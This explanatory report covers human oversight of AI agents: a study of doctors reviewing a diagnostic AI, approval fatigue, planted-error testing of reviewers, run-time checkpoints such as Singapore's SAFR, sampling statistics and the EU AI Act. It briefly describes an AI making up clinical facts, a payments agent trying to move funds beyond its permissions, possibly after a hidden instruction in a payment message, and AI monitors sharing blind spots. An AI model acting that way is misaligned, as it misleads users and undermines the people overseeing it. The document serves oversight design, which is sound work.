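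### Doctors who reviewed an AI's consultations

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a Google AI system whose work a doctor reviews afterwards. The system interviews patients by text but is not allowed to give them a diagnosis or treatment advice. It then writes up the case with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The doctor reads and edits these, then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

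Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. They went through each scenario three times, once with the AI, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers followed the same rule against giving advice as the AI. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interviews, and a separate group of doctors judged the results.

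The reviewing doctors approved the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. They needed about 40% less time than doctors had taken for full consultations by text in an earlier study. They read the messages critically. Across all three groups, they thought about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically significant edit, and they consistently corrected facts the AI had made up.

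However, the independent doctors judged that the reviewing doctors' edits improved the diagnosis in only 6.7% of the AI's scenarios and worsened it in 21.7%. They rated the reviewing doctor's final decision favourably in only half of the AI's cases. Their most common objection was that the doctor had not edited the notes appropriately. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have disagreed about what the notes were for, since some reviewers edited them with billing or other readers in mind.

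The study shows that experienced people can review an AI's work attentively and still not improve it. It provides much less evidence about fatigue in someone like an analyst who approves an agent's recommendations every day for a year. The doctors knew they were taking part in a study, and each reviewed about nine cases if they shared the work equally.

### How to test whether approval is real

An agent that needs approval for every important action is only as safe as its reviewers' decisions, so Hsu and colleagues want evidence of how reviewers behave. They would check the times, edits and rejections in the approval log, and whether the screen shows reviewers exactly what the action will affect and what will happen if they approve it.

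Each of these measures can mislead. An analyst who approves a case after four seconds cannot have read 12 pages of transactions, but one who takes ten minutes may have spent them on something else. A bank should therefore compare the time with the amount of material and check whether the analyst opened it. Edits show that the reviewer was paying some attention, but in the doctors' study they often made the diagnosis worse. A low rejection rate might only mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes, but it is suspicious if a separate check finds that the agent is wrong in 2% of cases and an analyst has rejected none of the last 2,000.

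A more direct test is to insert wrong proposals and see whether reviewers catch them. Hsu and colleagues call this habituation testing. A tester might take a real alert and add to the agent's draft a salary payment that does not appear in the customer's records. An analyst then receives the draft along with the day's ordinary work. If the analyst approves it, software blocks the action, so the customer is unaffected and the bank learns that the analyst missed the error.

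A bank needs more than a handful of these tests. If its analysts catch 18 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. To show with 95% confidence that its analysts miss no more than one error in ten, the bank would need to plant about 30 errors and have the analysts catch all of them.

The planted errors must also be as hard to find as real ones. A bank would learn very little by planting a $9 million payment in a pensioner's account, because analysts would easily notice it. Analysts who know about the tests may check more carefully, which is useful if the tests continue all year but misleading if they last for only one week before an audit. Airport security staff face similar tests, in which X-ray machines sometimes add pictures of weapons to the images of real bags.

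If the bank punishes analysts for every planted error they miss, they may start rejecting anything slightly unusual, so the bank should also count the good proposals they reject. Hsu and colleagues want labour protections and safeguards against punitive use of these tests, and acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the tests predict how reviewers handle unusual real cases. When most of a team misses the same error, the workload or the screen is a more likely cause than carelessness.

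If approval turns out to be a formality, the bank can give its analysts fewer cases, or accept that the agent is acting alone and control it accordingly. Keeping the approval button and changing nothing is the worst choice, because managers will continue to rely on a safeguard that isn't working.

### In, on and over the loop

Researchers describe a supervisor's position by its relation to the "loop" in which a system observes, decides and acts.

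| Position | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves or rejects an action before it happens | It is slow, and attention fades |
| On the loop | Watches the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong | The person may notice too late |
| Over the loop | Sets goals and limits before the agent starts, and inspects the results afterwards | The limits may not cover a case that nobody foresaw |

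Terms vary, and some researchers treat the third position as a form of the second. Baum and colleagues call it anticipatory oversight and argue that agents make it necessary. A supervisor who steps in on individual actions takes away the independence that made the agent useful, but one who looks only at overall patterns may not recognise a harmful pattern until after the damage has happened.

One proposal is for the person in charge to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, setting out rules, constraints, values, and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter over. The agent plans and acts within the agenda. Afterwards, the person reads the logs and the agent's justifications and revises the agenda for next time.

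The research leader might let her agent accept meetings with colleagues and decline low-priority requests, but forbid it to discuss unpublished results with journalists. She might also want to see any message from a student in distress. A week later she finds in the log that the agent followed her rule about low-priority requests and turned down a former student who needed a reference, so she adds an exception.

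Writing the agenda is harder than briefing a new employee. A manager can ask an employee whether they understand why confidentiality matters, and correct them if they don't. Baum and colleagues point out that an AI agent has no professional training to rely on, and that talking to it may not change how it behaves later. The person in charge therefore has to state reasons that an experienced colleague would take for granted. Otherwise, the agent can perform each step well and still fail to do what the user wants. For example, a self-driving car could brake and merge perfectly while rushing a passenger who cares more about arriving safely.

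Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not a test of real agents. They make a persuasive case that approving each action cannot be the main safeguard. But some parts of an agenda are more reliable than others. Software can enforce "no payments above $500", while "treat vulnerable customers with care" depends on how the agent interprets it. The most dangerous actions need limits that software can enforce.

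Anticipatory oversight also requires people to be available while the agent works, because the agenda's handover conditions specify when a person must get involved.

### Which actions still need approval

A bank that supervises its agents in this way sorts their actions by consequence. Suppose that of the 20,000 actions a day, 17,500 only read or calculate, 2,400 make internal changes that are easy to undo, and 100 are hard to reverse. If reviewers spend five minutes on each of the 100 and two minutes on each of 300 others picked at random, they need just over 18 hours. Two or three people can do this, and they spend ten times as long on each hard-to-reverse action as they would if they spent 30 seconds on every action.

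In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) recommend asking for approval when an action is consequential or hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when the action affects someone other than the person who delegated it. The request is only useful if it comes before the action, because a reviewer who is asked after a payment has gone through, for example, can no longer stop it.

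The bank also has to choose thresholds, such as the largest refund an agent may issue alone. A lower threshold sends reviewers more requests, and too many bring back approval fatigue. If reviewers approve every refund between $50 and $100 for six months, and separate checks confirm that nearly all were correct, the bank can reasonably raise the threshold to $100. It should add a daily limit per customer so that nobody can avoid the threshold by splitting a large refund into several small ones.

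Buyers can find out little about where existing agents stop for approval. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents and recorded which features each document described clearly. Forty-six of the documents were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

| Feature | Documents that described it clearly, out of 63 |
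|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 |
| Records for monitoring | 37 |
| Where the agent stops for a check | 6 |
| A check by something independent of the agent | 4 |
| How to recover from a wrong action | 2 |
| How somebody can challenge an action | 1 |

The sample was not random, and a research paper may have no reason to describe a complaints procedure. Companies may also have controls they don't publish. Still, a buyer who reads such documents will usually learn that an agent keeps records, but not who can stop it or how to correct a mistake.

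### What a sample can find

Checking 300 random actions is a good way to detect common faults. As with 300 test runs, there is a 95% chance of meeting a fault that affects 1% of the agent's actions. If the fault affects only one action in 10,000, the chance falls to

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 3%

At 20,000 actions a day, the rarer fault happens about twice a day. A bank that checks 300 actions a day would take 34 days on average to find one, and nearly 70 would have happened by then.

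Reviewers are more likely to find a fault if they focus on the actions where faults are likely. Suppose 500 of the day's actions rely on incomplete records, and one of the two daily faults is among them. Checking 200 of those actions gives a 40% chance of finding that fault each day. The remaining 100 checks should stay random, because otherwise the bank will only find the kinds of fault it already expects.

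Trends can reveal problems that no single action shows. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases a day and normally passes about 80 to a person. After an update, it passes on only 50. Chance would very rarely produce such a large drop, so a supervisor should find out why. The new model may be better at difficult cases, or it may have stopped recognising them. To tell which, the supervisor has to read some of the cases that the old version would have passed on.

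The bank could also have a second AI model check all 20,000 actions and send the suspicious ones to people. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which can make the oversight itself hard for people to understand and verify. For example, both models might accept the same forged invoice. The bank can use planted errors to test the checking model as well as its analysts.

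Supervisors need agreed rules for responding to a bad result. OpenAI's on-call staff had no such rules before the break-in at Hugging Face. A bank could make it a rule to suspend an agent after two unexplained attempts to move money in one day, and let the person on duty apply the rule without asking a manager. If a fault returns after a repair, the bank should redesign the agent or remove the permission that makes the fault dangerous.

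### Supervising a payments agent

Hsu and colleagues follow one agent through these layers of control. The agent works on payment exceptions, payments that a bank's systems could not process automatically, perhaps because the name and account number don't match. The vendor's tests show that it is good at such tasks.

The bank's governance process first decides how much risk to accept. No agent may move money on its own, and a person must approve anything that goes to a customer. The agent's Profile, the document that states what it may do, turns these rules into specific limits. The agent may read records, analyse them, draft text and write internal notes. It may not move funds or contact anybody outside the bank, and a person approves its material actions. Only the bank has tested these claims.

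The next control is the agent's identity credential. It refers to the agent's Profile, so the payments platform can check the Profile before accepting a request. The credential alone would show whose agent it is, but not whether anyone had tested it for this work.

If the agent tries to move funds, the run-time control system, which checks each action before it happens, blocks the attempt and records it, even if nobody is watching. A supervisor should still find out why the agent tried, because the cause could be a hidden instruction in a payment message or a confusing sentence in the agent's own instructions. The same cause could also lead the agent to write a wrong internal note, which the control system would allow.

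Later, the vendor releases a new model, and the bank suspends the Profile until a retest. Reviewers approving the agent's work one case at a time might not have noticed the difference, since the first few hundred cases might have looked normal.

### Singapore's checkpoint before each action

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has proposed a design for the run-time layer in *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), which it worked on with banks and technology firms and published on 3 July 2026. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), the safeguards are needed because agents increasingly act at a speed "beyond practical human intervention".

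SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. The agent must declare its intended action. Software then checks the agent's identity and delegated authority, the institution's controls and the relevant risk thresholds. The software decides how to handle the request and records the decision in a log that reveals tampering. Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework also covers when to trigger human review, and that it is for agents that act on their own, for instance by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications.

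Under this design, people write the rules and handle the exceptions, while software applies the rules to every action. This division makes sense because people would tire of checking thousands of payments. But the checkpoint can enforce only written rules. If an agent with a $500 limit sends $400 to the wrong supplier, the payment may pass every check. If cautious managers set the thresholds so low that half of all actions go to a person, the bank's staff are back to approving thousands of actions a day.

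SAFR specifies how to enforce limits, while the Profile states what the limits are and how well they have been tested. Hsu and colleagues think each needs the other, because outsiders cannot inspect limits that exist only inside a control system, and a document cannot block a payment. Banks in Singapore don't have to adopt the framework. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of supervisors' expectations, and that it doesn't indicate what future guidance will contain.

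### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its setting. The people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that something is wrong
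- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or ignore, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 26 adds that organisations using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties start in December 2027 for the Act's main list of high-risk uses, and they would probably not apply to the bank's agents in these examples.

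The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Its one strict rule of this kind covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in some police, border and asylum work.

Baum and colleagues think anticipatory oversight is arguably in line with Article 14. That seems right if the organisation also has someone who can step in, because rules written in advance do not interrupt an agent that is already running. A company that set an agent's limits, left it running all weekend and read the logs afterwards would struggle to show that anybody could have stopped it in time.

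Mitchell and colleagues criticise such rules for a different reason. The rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people realistically can do it. Warning an analyst about over-reliance, for example, doesn't give them more time for each case. A certifier could partly fill this gap by asking for the results of planted-error tests as well as a description of the stop button.

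### Widening an agent's freedom gradually

Human supervisors can start by watching an agent closely and relax supervision as evidence accumulates. Zhu and Cai call this "justified delegation". They would let an agent do more only where there is evidence that its authority is clearly bounded, somebody can detect its failures and recover from them, and people can control it effectively. Utah's pilot for renewing prescriptions follows a similar pattern, with doctors reviewing the first renewals before the system continues alone.

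Bengio and colleagues list ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including human oversight, giving an agent as few permissions as possible, and being able to interrupt it. They also recommend a gradual rollout, as in clinical trials, when studying how AI affects people's mental health. They caution that the evidence for the ten principles varies widely and that some practices are much easier to implement than others.

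Gradual expansion works well for frequent actions with visible results. After 5,000 internal notes, a bank has a fairly good idea of how often its agent writes a wrong one. It works badly for rare and serious decisions because there may never be enough of them to learn from, and handling 5,000 notes correctly shows very little about whether the agent should be allowed to freeze accounts. The bank also needs a way to reduce the agent's freedom, which managers may resist once they have moved the reviewers to other jobs.

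### Decisions that need a person every time

Some people think a person should always make or approve certain decisions, however reliable the agent becomes. One reason is that some mistakes cannot be undone. A good average record does not make up for the harm they cause, and the last chance to prevent it comes just before the action. Another reason is fairness. A customer whose account the bank is about to freeze may have an explanation that no rule anticipated, and can reasonably expect somebody to consider it. EU data protection law reflects this idea by generally giving people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them.

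The evidence on attention is the best objection to this view. An analyst who freezes 300 accounts a day on an agent's advice isn't really considering anyone's explanation. Requiring a person to decide only helps if the organisation keeps the number of decisions manageable, gives the person the underlying records, and makes it acceptable to disagree with the agent. Limited attention is also a good reason to stop asking people to approve trivial actions, since those requests leave less attention for serious ones.

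### When the harm falls on one person

Supervision through rules, samples and trends can miss harm to individuals. Suppose the payments agent wrongly marks a tenant's rent payment as a possible duplicate and leaves it in a queue for nine days, and the tenant receives a warning from the landlord. The bank's dashboard still shows that the agent handled 99.99% of payments correctly that week.

A person affected by an agent's action, such as a tenant, may not know that an agent was involved. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an operator can have a complete technical record of an action while the person it affected has no notice of it, no reference number and no way to have it corrected. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that people who never chose to use an agent need their own ways to learn about its actions, challenge them and get a remedy.

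It may also be unclear who is responsible. A committee approved the limits, an engineer turned them into settings, a vendor supplied the model and a reviewer checked a sample that didn't include the rent. Each could honestly say that they had done their own job. Baum and colleagues identify four places where anticipatory oversight can fail, which helps to separate these responsibilities. In the tenant's case, they might look like this:

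| Failure | What went wrong | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Nobody set a time limit for held payments | The committee |
| Translation | The limit was one day, but the setting said ten | The engineer |
| Compliance | The setting was correct, but the agent ignored it | The vendor and the run-time controls |
| Inspection | Reports of late payments arrived, but nobody read them | The supervisors |

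Baum and colleagues also argue that whoever sets an agent's limits must answer for what it does within them, even if they are not at fault, because they could have taken precautions. They call this strict moral answerability. Under it, somebody would owe the tenant an explanation, but this moral duty doesn't cover the landlord's late fee. It is also harder to apply when a committee sets limits for thousands of agents and its members change every year.

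A bank can make this duty practical by naming one owner for each agent, telling customers when an agent has held their payment, and giving them a number to call. It should also send their complaints to the people who supervise the agent. A fault that affects one payment in 10,000 could take a month to show up in a daily sample of 300 payments, but the tenant may well notice it on the first day.
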